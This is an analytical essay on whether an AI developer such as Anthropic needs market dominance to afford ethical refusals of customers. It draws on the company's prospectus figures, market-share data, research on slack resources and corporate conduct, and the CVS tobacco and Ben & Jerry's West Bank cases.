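# Does a safety-minded AI developer need market dominance to afford ethical refusals?

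## What it means for a company to afford a refusal

An ethical refusal is a company's decision to decline a customer, a use or a sale on stated moral grounds, giving up revenue it could lawfully earn. Some AI developers that describe themselves as safety-minded argue that only a leading company can afford such refusals, and they give this as one reason for staying among the leaders. Management researchers study a related claim, called the slack-resources hypothesis, that companies behave more responsibly when earlier financial success has left them resources to spare.

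Suppose a large customer offers an AI developer a contract on terms the developer thinks are wrong. People commonly say the developer must be strong to refuse and carry on, but they use "strong" to mean several different things: money in the bank, profit, models near the best available, and a market in which customers have nowhere else to go. A company can have any one of these without the others, and they do not all help it refuse in the same way.

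### Cash, profit, the frontier and dominance

A company can report a large loss and still have plenty of cash. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) found that the prospectus listed a loss of $80 billion for the first half of the year under standard accounting rules, along with $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. Most of the loss came from a change in the value of convertible notes, which are debts that turn into shares, and the change used no cash. Excluding that charge and some others, Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion.

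Run rate causes more confusion than either. It is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a year, so for a growing company it can far exceed what the company has actually earned. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's run rate at $47 billion in May 2026, while revenue for the first half of the year came to $16.3 billion. Both figures can be right, but Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that run rate is not a standard accounting measure and that companies define it differently. A company also cannot pay for a refusal with revenue it has yet to earn.

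The frontier is the small group of developers whose models are at or near the best available. Even the top developer may have almost no capability lead, which is how far, usually in months, its best model is ahead of its nearest rival's. Several companies can be at the frontier at once. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) counts models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as frontier models.

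A dominant company has enough market power to set prices and terms without losing many customers to rivals, which one of several leaders usually cannot do. A dominant company does not have to be profitable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), which set out how the Commission applies EU law on dominant companies, allow for a dominant company that is temporarily losing money.

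### Does any AI developer dominate a market?

Competition lawyers start with market share. The European Commission treats a share of 50% or more over a sustained period as enough evidence of dominance by itself, barring exceptional circumstances, and considers dominance generally unlikely below 40%. American courts require more. The U.S. Department of Justice withdrew its report *Competition And Monopoly* in 2009, but the cases it collects are still useful. The report cites no court that found monopoly power in a company with less than half its market, and it cites several appeals courts that looked for 70% or more. In both Europe and the United States, the power also has to last, which usually means that something keeps new competitors out.

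Two AI developers pass at least one of these markers in late 2026. Anthropic does so in business spending on APIs, the interfaces through which a company's own software calls a model. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) gives Anthropic 55% of that spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so the figure deserves some caution. OpenAI does so among consumers. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports Graphite's estimate that ChatGPT had more than 81% of September web and app sessions across six chatbots.

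Neither case is as strong as the headline share suggests. Menlo's own figures show Anthropic rising from 40% in a single year while Google fell from 21%, and the European Commission warns that high shares may prove short-lived in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles. Which company leads also depends on how the market is defined. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports which platform businesses mainly use to build agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps). Of the 162 businesses that named one, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and only 11% Anthropic. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies together hold 70% of the market for coding tools, with one far ahead of the other.

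Pricing is a more direct test, since a dominant company should be able to hold its terms. Anthropic was strict about discounts for large customers, which gave OpenAI an opening to offer more flexible ones, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*. Kharazian, who tracks business spending through the corporate spend platform Ramp, found that the average price of model use fell 21% in a month. In the same data, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic in October and 40.6% paid OpenAI, with many presumably paying both. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reached 6.3%, up 2.2 percentage points from September.

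ChatGPT's share of consumer use is the better candidate for dominance, but estimates of it conflict. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that the share was far below the September estimate, so the two probably measure different things. A large share of consumer chat sessions would also give OpenAI little power over a ministry or a bank choosing a supplier, the kind of customer likely to offer a contested contract. The regulators' inquiries described in *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) concern Arm's chip designs and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, not the market power of a frontier developer. On this evidence, no developer clearly dominates the market for frontier models sold to large organisations. If dominance were necessary, no developer could yet afford a costly refusal of such a customer.

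### What a refusal costs

A simple account of the cost has three terms:

> Cost of refusal = forgone profit + (probability of retaliation × its size) − gains in customers, staff and trust

Forgone profit is usually much smaller than the value of the contract, because serving the customer would have cost money. The difference depends on which costs the developer avoids by refusing. By Tully's count, Anthropic has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing capacity and must pay for 70% of that by value whether it uses the capacity or not. A developer in that position loses nearly all the revenue from a customer it turns away if it cannot sell the idle capacity to someone else, but it may lose almost nothing if other customers are waiting for that capacity.

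Retaliation is harm that a refused customer inflicts beyond ending its own purchases. The customer might press its own suppliers to drop the developer. A government also has legal powers, which is partly why Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon differed from an ordinary lost sale. The potential harm depends more on how many other things the customer controls than on the size of the contract. PitchBook (2026) described Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest shareholders and its largest revenue counterparties, and Amazon also supplies it with computing capacity. A serious quarrel with Amazon could therefore affect Anthropic's sales, funding and computing capacity at the same time.

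The gains from a refusal are the hardest part to estimate. Some customers may prefer a supplier that has shown it will refuse, and some employees may stay who would otherwise have left. These benefits tend to arrive slowly, and a company that has just refused something has an incentive to overstate them, so a cautious estimate would put them low.

The consequences of a refusal depend on replaceability, which is how easily the refused customer can get the same thing from another supplier. The harder that is, the more effect the refusal has, and the more reason the customer has to fight it with whatever pressure it can use. Dominance therefore makes it harder for other customers to leave during a dispute, but it also makes the refused customer more likely to start one.

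The company then has to compare the cost with its slack, meaning the resources it could spend or forgo without endangering what it must do. In money terms, slack is cash plus what the company can raise, minus its committed spending. Taken at face value, Anthropic's slack is about minus $238 billion. That is its $122 billion in cash, plus the $81.3 billion that CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) says it raised in November, minus roughly $441 billion of computing it cannot cancel. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts the cash at $131 billion and the total computing contracts at roughly $800 billion, which still gives a negative result.

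If slack means today's cash minus all committed spending, Anthropic has none, despite being one of the best-funded companies in the world. That calculation is misleading because the commitments fall due over time, and Anthropic expects to pay many of them out of future sales. A more usable measure covers a fixed period and subtracts only the committed spending that sales in that period will not cover. However, this measure relies on expected sales, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its obligations remain. Its slack can therefore shrink in exactly the circumstances in which the company needs it.

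In an invented example, a developer has $6 billion in cash and could raise another $4 billion. Over the next two years its committed spending exceeds its expected sales by $8 billion, so its slack is $2 billion. A customer offers it a two-year contract worth $200 million, of which $50 million would be profit. The developer objects to the terms and expects a refusal to bring it $30 million in other business. It also sees a 20% chance that the customer would retaliate by pressing other companies to stop buying from it, which would cost it $3 billion in profit.

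| Millions of dollars | Ignoring retaliation | Expected cost | If retaliation happens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forgone profit | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Retaliation | 0 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Gains | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Cost of refusal | 20 | 620 | 3,020 |
| Share of slack | 1% | 31% | 151% |

Without retaliation, the refusal costs 1% of slack, so a company that presented it as hard to afford would deserve some scepticism. With retaliation, the expected cost is 31 times as large, though still within the company's means. The board should worry about the last column, which shows a one-in-five chance of losing more than the company can bear. The formula gives that risk the same expected cost as a certain loss of $620 million, which the company could bear.

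Dominance would help this developer if it kept other customers from leaving. If half of them could not leave, retaliation would cost $1.5 billion and the developer's slack would cover the worst case. But a little over $1 billion of extra cash would also cover the worst case without any change in market share, so in this account dominance is only one way to afford a refusal.

### What a refusal puts at risk

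A company that says "we could not afford it" may mean that a refusal would cost a team its budget, threaten the company's survival, or make it fall behind the frontier. The first is an ordinary business cost. The comparison with slack measures the second. The third can happen to a company that is in no danger of closing.

Suppose the developer in the example must spend $1.5 billion of its $2 billion in slack on its next model to keep up with rivals. That leaves $500 million, less than the $620 million expected cost of refusal. The contract and the customer are the same, but the company can no longer afford to refuse because it has added the next model to the things it must fund.

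A developer that stays at the frontier so that it can afford to refuse may still have little money to spare. Frontier models are expensive, and if the developer treats whatever they cost as necessary, spending on them can use up its spare money as fast as its revenue grows. Anthropic's prospectus gives some sign of this pressure. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI development, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails. A company that sincerely believes this can become very rich and still feel free to give up very little.

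### Being able and being willing

A company with enough slack to refuse a contract may still not want to. Companies also sometimes refuse contracts they cannot really afford to lose, and take the damage. An outsider who sees a company accept a contract therefore cannot tell whether it was unable or unwilling to refuse, and the company itself will tend to say it was unable.

A company's legal form and who controls it mainly affect whether it is willing to refuse. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. Its seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose a majority of the board. These rules would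 make it hard for outside shareholders to vote down a refusal, which protects directors who want to make one, but they don't ensure that anyone will want to. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much the company would pay for safety.

### What would count as evidence

The strict claim is that a developer must dominate its market to make a costly refusal and carry on. It would be false if even one company with strong rivals refused a customer it knew could hurt it and was still in business and competitive some years later. Refusals of trivial sums should count for very little, since almost any company can afford them.

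When a dominant company takes money it had doubts about, that counts against the claim that dominance is enough to produce refusals. It doesn't refute the claim that a company needs dominance to afford them. But a safety strategy built on market leadership also needs something close to the first claim to be true, because market power only helps in this respect if the company uses it to refuse things.

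A weaker version of the claim is that dominance makes costly refusals more common or longer-lasting. The most useful test would compare how companies with similar financial slack but different market power respond to similar customers. The claim would gain support if the dominant companies kept refusing while the others gave way, and if companies dropped their refusals soon after rivals began taking their customers. It would lose support if refusals depended instead on cash or on the convictions of whoever controlled the votes. The record is also skewed, because companies tend to publicise the contracts they turn down and seldom announce the ones they took despite misgivings.

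## Research on whether companies with spare money behave better

Decades of management research have mostly found that companies with spare money behave modestly better than companies without it. Researchers agree much less about why, and few have asked whether market power also matters.

### Where the idea came from

Management theorists first used the concept of slack to explain how organisations survive bad years, and only later connected it to ethics. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March defined slack as the difference between a company's total resources and the payments it has to make. In good years this surplus pays for things the company doesn't strictly need, which it can cut in bad years to keep going. L. J. Bourgeois (1981) described slack as a cushion that lets a company adapt to pressure from inside or outside.

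According to the slack-resources hypothesis, managers who have unassigned money after a good year spend some of it on better working conditions, cleaner plants or local schools. If this is right, a company's profits in one year should predict its conduct in the next.

*The Corporate Social Performance–Financial Performance Link* (Waddock and Graves, 1997) tested that prediction on 469 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US listed companies. It measured conduct using scores from Kinder, Lydenberg, Domini (KLD), a firm that rated companies for investors. KLD scored each company from −2 to +2 on employee relations, products, community relations, the environment, and the treatment of women and minorities. It scored military contracts, nuclear power and involvement in South Africa only from −2 to 0. Three academic experts weighted the eight scores to make a single index. Employee relations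 got the most weight, at 16.8%, and military contracts got 8.6%.

Waddock and Graves compared companies' profits in 1989 with their conduct in 1990, and their conduct in 1990 with their profits in 1991, allowing for size, debt and industry. The table gives their coefficients. A smaller p-value means chance is a less likely explanation.

| Measure of profit | Effect of 1989 profit on 1990 conduct | Effect of 1990 conduct on 1991 profit |
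|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.19 to 1.23 (p < 0.001) | 0.024 (p < 0.01) |
| Return on equity | 0.11 (p < 0.10) | 0.081 (not significant) |
| Return on sales | 0.60 to 0.61 (p < 0.05) | 0.021 to 0.022 (p < 0.05) |

The two columns use different units, but neither effect is large when measured against standard deviations. A company whose return on assets was one standard deviation (5.8 percentage points) above average scored about 0.07 points higher on the index the next year, a fifth of a standard deviation. In the other direction, a score one standard deviation higher went with a return on assets about 0.9 percentage points higher.

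Waddock and Graves suggested that the two results might form a virtuous circle, in which profit pays for good conduct and good conduct brings in profit. But good management could also produce both columns of the table, even if no company spent spare money on conduct. Their regressions do not control for a company's conduct the year before, and a well-run company could be profitable in 1989, well rated in 1990 and profitable again in 1991. Waddock and Graves also had to infer slack from profit, although a profitable company may already have committed everything it earns.

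Waddock and Graves found that company size, whether measured by sales, assets or employees, had no significant effect on conduct. Size is different from market power, but their sample doesn't support the idea that the biggest companies are best able to act on principle.

### How strong is the link?

Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes (2003), in *Corporate social and financial performance*, pooled 52 studies with 33,878 observations and concluded that responsible conduct probably pays. A 2008 summary of their work with the same title, by the Dutch business school TIAS, gives the average correlation as 0.36 after statistical corrections, which accounts for about 13% of the differences between companies. *Strategic CSR*, a 2019 meta-analysis, calls the association small.

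Even 0.36 may overstate the link. Orlitzky and colleagues found higher correlations when researchers measured conduct by reputation, and people who rate a company's responsibility may partly be rating its success. *Institutional Logics in the Study of Organizations* (2015) examines the same number of observations and suggests that differences in outlook between academic fields shaped the published results. Some of the reported link may therefore come from how researchers studied it or which results journals tended to publish.

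A correlation between financial and social performance also doesn't show which causes the other, but research on this question supports the slack-resources hypothesis fairly well. A 2007 review by Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh, discussed in Rusinova and Wernicke's *Access to Finance and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2016), concluded that past financial performance explained much of the correlation, and that money affected conduct more than conduct affected money. *Slack‐resources hypothesis* (Melo, 2012) similarly found that higher market value added raised later social performance among 624 listed US companies from 2001 to 2007. Market value added is roughly the amount by which investors value a company above the capital they have put into it, so a company can score well because investors expect a lot from it, even if it has little cash.

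More direct measures of slack give less consistent results. Among 404 industrial companies in the S&P 500 between 2009 and 2016, those with more short-term assets relative to their short-term debts later earned better social scores, but not better environmental ones. Among high-tech and healthcare companies, even the link with social scores was too weak to distinguish from chance. Shahzad, Mousa and Sharfman (2016), in *The implications of slack heterogeneity for the slack-resources and corporate social performance*, separated financial slack from spare staff and spare capacity to innovate. They found that the three kinds had different effects on conduct, so knowing only that a company has slack is not enough to predict what it will do.

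### What happens when the money changes

A better test needs an outside event that makes some companies richer or poorer for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Economists call this a natural experiment. Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman (2012), in *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness*, found one in the dot-com bubble, but they began with a simple model. A company has an amount of cash, Γ, to divide between productive capital, K, and spending on good conduct, G:

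> K + G ≤ Γ

In the model, the first units of capital earn very high returns, so a company with little cash puts all of it into capital and spends nothing on good conduct. Above a threshold, it splits each extra dollar between the two. Once it can pay for all the capital and good conduct it wants, extra cash doesn't change its spending on either. These predictions hold whether managers spend on good conduct out of conviction or for profit.

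The model complicates the idea of getting rich in order to behave well, because a company with very productive uses for capital, such as a frontier AI developer, needs more cash before money stops being a constraint.

To test the model, Hong and colleagues used the share price bubble of 1996 to 2000, which let companies that had been short of finance raise money cheaply. They sorted S&P 500 companies by how financially constrained they had been in 1991 and 1992, then followed their KLD conduct scores until 2008. Overall, more constrained companies had lower scores. For example, a bond rating one standard deviation better went with a conduct score 0.45 points higher, about 19% of a standard deviation. Constrained companies improved relative to the others during the bubble, then lost that gain when it ended.

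That reversal matters as much as the improvement, because companies that behave better when money is cheap may stop when it no longer is. Hong and colleagues also found that conduct responded more to financial conditions than research spending or capital investment did, which they took as a sign that companies do not regard good conduct as part of their core business. Their strongest evidence, the bubble test, excludes technology companies, the ones most like AI developers, because the bubble might have changed those companies' conduct in other ways.

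Rusinova and Wernicke studied a different windfall and found nearly the opposite pattern. In 2004 a US law let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of the usual 35%. Rusinova and Wernicke followed 908 companies, 253 of which used the tax holiday. Companies that already had easy access to finance raised their KLD scores by about one point. Among the most financially constrained companies, the score for good practices, which KLD counts as strengths, fell by about three-quarters of a point. Rusinova and Wernicke think these companies had been using good conduct to reassure investors, and did less of it when they needed less outside money.

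Both teams found that money affects conduct, but they disagree about which companies behave better when they have more of it. Hong and colleagues would expect a windfall to improve conduct most at a company that had been short of cash. Rusinova and Wernicke's evidence suggests it might instead remove one of that company's reasons for behaving well. Rusinova and Wernicke studied smaller companies as well as large ones, and a different kind of windfall, which may explain part of the disagreement.

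### Injuries and accidents

Ratings can reward good publicity, so injury records are a useful check. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched injury records from US workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with their owners' finances. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries rose the following year by about 5.6% of the average rate. The paper also studied three events that changed companies' cash flow: the 2004 tax holiday, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. Injuries generally fell where cash flow improved and rose where it worsened, especially in companies with heavy debts. The estimates imply that one standard deviation of extra cash flow would cut injuries by roughly 8% to 12%.

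Companies holding more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. Debt still reliably predicted injuries. The pressure to pay others may therefore affect companies' conduct more than the amount of cash they hold. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) supports this view, finding that workplaces became more dangerous after companies broke the terms of their loans and their lenders gained more control.

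Spare money also has to be available to the person making the decision. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed it partly on a decision not to replace a worn valve because of pressure to cut costs. BP as a whole was making billions of dollars in profit at the time.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) provides older evidence from 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. It compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its profit margin the year before. Less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially if they were small or medium-sized. The average airline in the sample had only about 1.3 accidents a year, so it is hard to separate the effect of profit from that of other financial pressures.

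Later work complicates this result. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports on Madsen's analysis of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their results were far above or far below their recent past. Each 10% gap between performance and profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7% fall in the likelihood of an accident. Airlines close to their targets were the riskiest, perhaps because a small saving could decide whether they met them. A company with plenty of spare money can still cut corners to meet a profit target it has promised.

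### A boom also raises the price of restraint

The slack-resources hypothesis treats success as a source of money, but success also makes it more expensive to hold back. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, separated these two effects in US metal mines. When the world price of a metal rises, a mine has more money for safety equipment. Every hour it spends on training or on slowing production down also costs it more in lost sales. Their model adds up three effects of a higher price:

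> Change in accidents = effect of producing more (+) + effect of training less (+) + effect of buying more safety equipment (−)

Higher metal prices give mines more money, which could make them safer or less safe overall. Across three decades of prices for 16 metals, a 1% rise in the price of a mine's own metal led to 0.15% more injuries per full-time worker and 0.13% more violations of safety rules. Violations that inspectors blamed on negligence or wilful conduct rose by 0.05%.

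Charles and colleagues then looked for cases in which a mine had more cash available but no greater incentive to increase production. Many companies own mines that produce different metals, and a parent company can move cash between them. When the price of a sister mine's metal rose, a mine's injury rate fell. Extra cash therefore improved safety, as the slack-resources hypothesis predicts, but when the cash came from a higher price for the mine's own metal, the incentive to produce more outweighed this effect.

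This is the most relevant result in the literature for a company that hopes to afford refusals by succeeding in its main market. When an AI developer's sales boom, it gets richer, but it also gives up more valuable business if it refuses a customer, delays a model or moves computing capacity to safety work. Money from elsewhere, such as an endowment or an unrelated business, would give it slack without increasing what it loses through restraint. However, a mine's choice between safety and output is only roughly comparable to turning down a customer. A developer with other buyers waiting might even lose less by refusing one in a boom.

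### Good managers and self-interested ones

Some researchers think good conduct mainly leads to profit, rather than the other way round. On this view, good conduct is part of good management, because companies that treat employees, customers and neighbours well may lose fewer staff and get into fewer disputes. The best evidence comes from a study by Caroline Flammer, which *Search Heuristics Under Multiple Objectives* (2026) describes. Flammer compared companies whose shareholders narrowly approved proposals on social responsibility with companies whose shareholders narrowly rejected them. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, since a few votes decided each outcome. The companies that approved the proposals performed better financially afterwards.

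If responsible conduct pays for itself, a company needs less spare money to afford it. This argument probably applies to some refusals, such as one that keeps valuable employees from leaving, but it applies less easily to one that antagonizes a powerful customer. *Search Heuristics Under Multiple Objectives* also notes that the link between conduct and profit is weak when a company's good conduct has little to do with how it makes money, as when a bank profits from lending and builds its reputation through philanthropy.

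Companies with spare money may also behave better because managers spend it on causes that improve their own standing, at shareholders' expense. Cheng, Hong and Shue, in *Do Managers Do Good With Other People's Money?*, tested this idea with a 2003 cut in US dividend taxes, which increased the after-tax value of managers' shares, so more of the money they spent was their own. Ratings for good conduct fell by more in companies where managers owned a moderate stake than in companies where they owned very little or a great deal. Cheng and colleagues also found that conduct ratings grew more slowly after shareholders narrowly passed proposals that tightened their control of management.

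Mattingly and Olsen (2018), in *Performance Outcomes Of Investing Slack Resources In Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that spending spare money on social responsibility was associated with better accounting results but a negative stock market reaction. A manager who expects that reaction needs both money and protection from shareholders.

A chief executive who turns down a contract for the sake of a good reputation has still turned it down, so the self-interest account matters less for refusals than it seems to. The practical worry is that the refusal might not last once the praise stopped or the executive left. The account also suggests that two companies with the same amount of spare money could behave very differently if shareholders had more control over one of them.

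### Does competition wear down ethics?

All of this work concerns money, which is a separate question from market power. The best-known argument that competition makes ethical conduct harder is in Andrei Shleifer's *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004). Suppose one factory cuts its costs by employing children. It can then lower its prices, and its rivals have to employ children too or lose customers, even if their owners hate the practice. Shleifer applied similar reasoning to bribery, high executive pay and the manipulation of company earnings. On this view, a company without serious rivals can act on scruples that would put it at a disadvantage in a competitive market.

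Shleifer argued that competition may improve behaviour in the long run, because it makes societies richer and richer people tend to be willing to pay more for ethical conduct. He therefore did not conclude that less competition would make the world more ethical. This long-run effect does little to help a company facing a rival's lower price this year.

Other economists have found that competition improves conduct even in the shorter run. Daniel Fernández-Kranz and Juan Santaló, in *When Necessity Becomes a Virtue* (2010), found better social ratings among US companies in more competitive industries, but this could reflect other differences between industries. Flammer, in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2015), used a stronger design based on large cuts in US import tariffs between 1992 and 2005. The cuts exposed some American manufacturers to new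 foreign competition, and they responded by doing more on social responsibility. Flammer attributes this to companies using good conduct to stand out from their rivals.

These findings and Shleifer's argument can both be right, because they concern different kinds of conduct. Competition should encourage good behaviour that customers can see and are willing to pay for, and discourage good behaviour that raises costs without winning customers. A developer's refusal of a contested contract has elements of both. The refusal is public, and people who admire it may switch to the developer's products. But the customer it turns away may take its money to a willing rival, which can spend it on its next model.

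The case for dominance therefore depends on whether a developer's other customers approve of the refusal. If most of them do, competition could reward it, and dominance would add little. If they are indifferent, Shleifer's reasoning applies and market power would help. The two empirical studies also weaken the strict claim that only a dominant company can afford principles, since companies in competitive markets had the better ratings. However, the conduct behind those ratings may have cost the companies very little.

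### Spending money and turning it away

Researchers seldom measure ethical refusals, which is the biggest problem with applying this research to them. KLD's ratings reward philanthropy, pension benefits and recycling, and penalise fines and layoffs. The closest they come to measuring refused revenue is the military category that Waddock and Graves used, in which a company with more than $10 million in weapons-related contracts could count as a major concern. A company that had turned down such a contract got the same neutral score as one that had never been offered one. Hong and colleagues dropped KLD's category for controversial lines of business, arguing that a company can do little to change the business it is in.

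Refusals also carry less predictable risks than spending does. A company that gives $10 million to local schools knows what the gift will cost and can give less next year. A company that refuses a government contract risks retaliation of unknown size and can't easily reverse its decision without embarrassment. Accident records are a closer comparison to refusals because safety measures can reduce a company's output, but an airline doesn't antagonize anyone by maintaining its planes.

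Nearly all the ratings research covers established, listed companies, and the average company in Waddock and Graves's sample earned a 5.5% return on its assets. These companies' revenue changed slowly enough that one year's profit was a reasonable guide to the next year's spare money. A frontier AI developer's spare money, by contrast, could double or disappear between annual ratings.

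## CVS and Ben & Jerry's: two refusals outside technology

Ratings of company conduct rarely record refusals, so the evidence has to come from individual cases. In February 2014 the American drugstore chain CVS Caremark announced that it would stop selling tobacco. In July 2021 the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Both companies had ample financial backing. CVS carried out its decision, but Ben & Jerry's owner overrode the ice-cream maker's decision within a year.

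### CVS gives up cigarettes

CVS promised to stop selling cigarettes, cigars and chewing tobacco in more than 7,600 stores by October 2014. Felberbaum (2014) reported in *CVS Caremark plans to stop tobacco products sales* that the company expected to lose about $2 billion a year in revenue. Pitt Pharmacy, the school where CVS's chief executive Larry Merlo trained, put this at about 3% of overall sales. That seems too high for the whole company, though it fits the drugstores alone. CVS took in about $127 billion in 2013, including its business managing prescription benefits for employers and insurers, so $2 billion was closer to 1.6%.

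The effect on profit was smaller still. CVS left its 2014 earnings forecast unchanged, and PBS reported that the company said it had found other ways to offset the lost profit. CVS also had little retaliation to fear, because a smoker who could no longer buy cigarettes there could do little except shop somewhere else. The company began to benefit on the day of the announcement, when Obama (2014) praised it in *Statement on CVS Caremark Corporation's Decision Not To Sell Tobacco Products* for setting "a powerful example".

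CVS was a leading drugstore chain but not a dominant one. It was the second-largest in the country, though POZ's *CVS to Stop Tobacco Sales* (2014) ranks it first by prescription revenue, and its main rival, Walgreens, went on selling tobacco. Much smaller shops had already made the same choice as CVS. In *Why California retailers stop selling tobacco products*, McDaniel and Malone (2011) studied four pharmacies and three grocery stores that had voluntarily given up tobacco sales. A retailer evidently needed neither market power nor CVS's wealth to stop selling tobacco.

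CVS's total revenue rose by about 10% in 2014, to roughly $139 billion, even though general merchandise sales in its stores fell. Its share price rose by more than 40% between the tobacco announcement and the end of the year. The decision probably explains little of either rise, since the prescription benefits business was growing fast and the overall stock market was rising. But investors did not punish the company for long, if at all.

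The decision also seems to have reduced smoking somewhat. CVS itself had doubted that it would, according to press accounts that Glantz (2014) disputed in *CVS pharamacies end the sale of cigarettes*. Jennifer Polinski and co-authors (2017), several of whom worked for CVS, compared cigarette purchases before and after the change. Households that had bought their cigarettes only at CVS were 38% more likely to stop buying them than households that bought them elsewhere. In states where CVS had a large share of the pharmacies, cigarette sales fell by roughly an extra 1%. A household that stops recording purchases has not necessarily stopped smoking, and CVS had an interest in the result. Still, some smokers apparently didn't switch to another store, which suggests that a refusal can have an effect even when customers can easily buy the product elsewhere.

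### A refusal that suits the business plan

CVS had good commercial reasons to stop selling tobacco. It was turning from a chain of shops into a health-care company, with clinics in its stores and partnerships with hospitals and doctors, and it was awkward to sell cigarettes alongside help in staying healthy. Merlo told reporters that the decision "underscores our role in the evolving healthcare marketplace" (Drug Store News, *CVS Caremark to stop selling tobacco in all store locations*). CVS offered its new quit-smoking programme to members of the prescription plans it managed, and by September it had renamed itself CVS Health. POZ's *CVS Stops Selling Tobacco* (2014) notes that the change might make the company more attractive to clinic partners, and that CVS planned to run 1,500 clinics by 2017.

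The timing of CVS's decision suggests that business considerations mattered a great deal. The US Surgeon General had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, but CVS acted on the moral case only half a century later, once its health-care business had grown large.

On the other hand, a good business case did not persuade every drugstore chain to stop selling cigarettes. Other large chains were also adding clinics and expanding into health care, according to the Sentinel-Tribune, yet Walgreens still sold cigarettes. Perhaps CVS's managers cared more, or perhaps they had stronger commercial reasons, because CVS also managed prescription benefits for clients who end up paying for smokers' illnesses. An outsider can't tell which from a single decision.

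CVS has never had to decide whether to keep refusing when doing so would hurt its business, so we can't infer much from the case about whether it would sacrifice substantial profit for a principle. A refusal that suits the business is more likely to last, though, because nobody inside the company has much reason to reverse it.

### The board Unilever agreed not to dismiss

Unilever, the British consumer goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $326 million (Unilever, 2000). Ben & Jerry's was then a small listed company known for its political campaigning. The year before, it had made $13.5 million in operating income on sales of $237 million. Its founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, wanted the campaigning to survive the sale, and Unilever had rival bidders to beat, so Unilever accepted some unusual terms.

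*Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), a court filing, includes the merger agreement, which created an 11-seat board. Seven independent Class I directors would choose their own successors. A company called Meadowbrook Lane would name two directors, Unilever would name one, and the chief executive would hold the last seat. Unilever's American subsidiary, which became the sole shareholder, promised not to remove an independent director unless a majority of that director's class requested it in writing.

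The agreement gave the board "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand's integrity. The board could stop the chief executive from licensing the Ben & Jerry's name in any way that a majority reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever chose the chief executive after consulting the board's representatives, had the final say on the annual business plan, and kept primary responsibility for finance, operations and everything else not given to the board.

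These two sets of powers overlap. A decision to stop licensing ice cream in a particular territory concerns the brand and the social mission, but is also an operational decision with financial effects. The agreement worked as long as Unilever chose not to fight the board over such decisions. In 2008 the board objected to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever dropped the plan, according to Ben & Jerry's *Verified Complaint* (2022). The complaint also quotes a Unilever lawyer who had worked on the deal and thought the board would be permanent: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

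### Unilever sells the Israeli business

The board had received complaints about sales in the West Bank since 2013, and some of its members and managers visited the region in 2019. It later voted unanimously to stop the sales, with the support of Unilever's own appointee. The complaint dates that decision to May 2021, while Human Rights Watch (2021) cites the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, as the source for a resolution in July 2020. When the company announced the decision in July 2021, Unilever said publicly that it had always recognised the board's right to make decisions about the social mission.

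American states reacted quickly. Thirty-three of them had laws against boycotts of Israel, according to a letter from state attorneys general published by the Florida Attorney General. New Jersey and Arizona moved to withdraw a combined $325 million from Unilever, according to Chief Investment Officer's *States Divest Unilever Stock Over Ben & Jerry's Boycott*. New York's pension fund, which held $111 million of Unilever shares, restricted its holdings (Israel Hayom, 2021). Colorado's voted to begin divesting $42 million (Israel Hayom, 2022). In June 2022, a Michigan police and fire pension fund filed a class action on behalf of Unilever's shareholders.

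These sums come to $478 million, less than half of one percent of Unilever's value of more than $100 billion. When a pension fund sells shares, another investor buys them, so the company loses no cash. The pressure never threatened Unilever's survival. But the dispute caused the company far more trouble than the West Bank ice-cream trade could have been worth, and its managers had little reason to put up with that for a decision they had not made.

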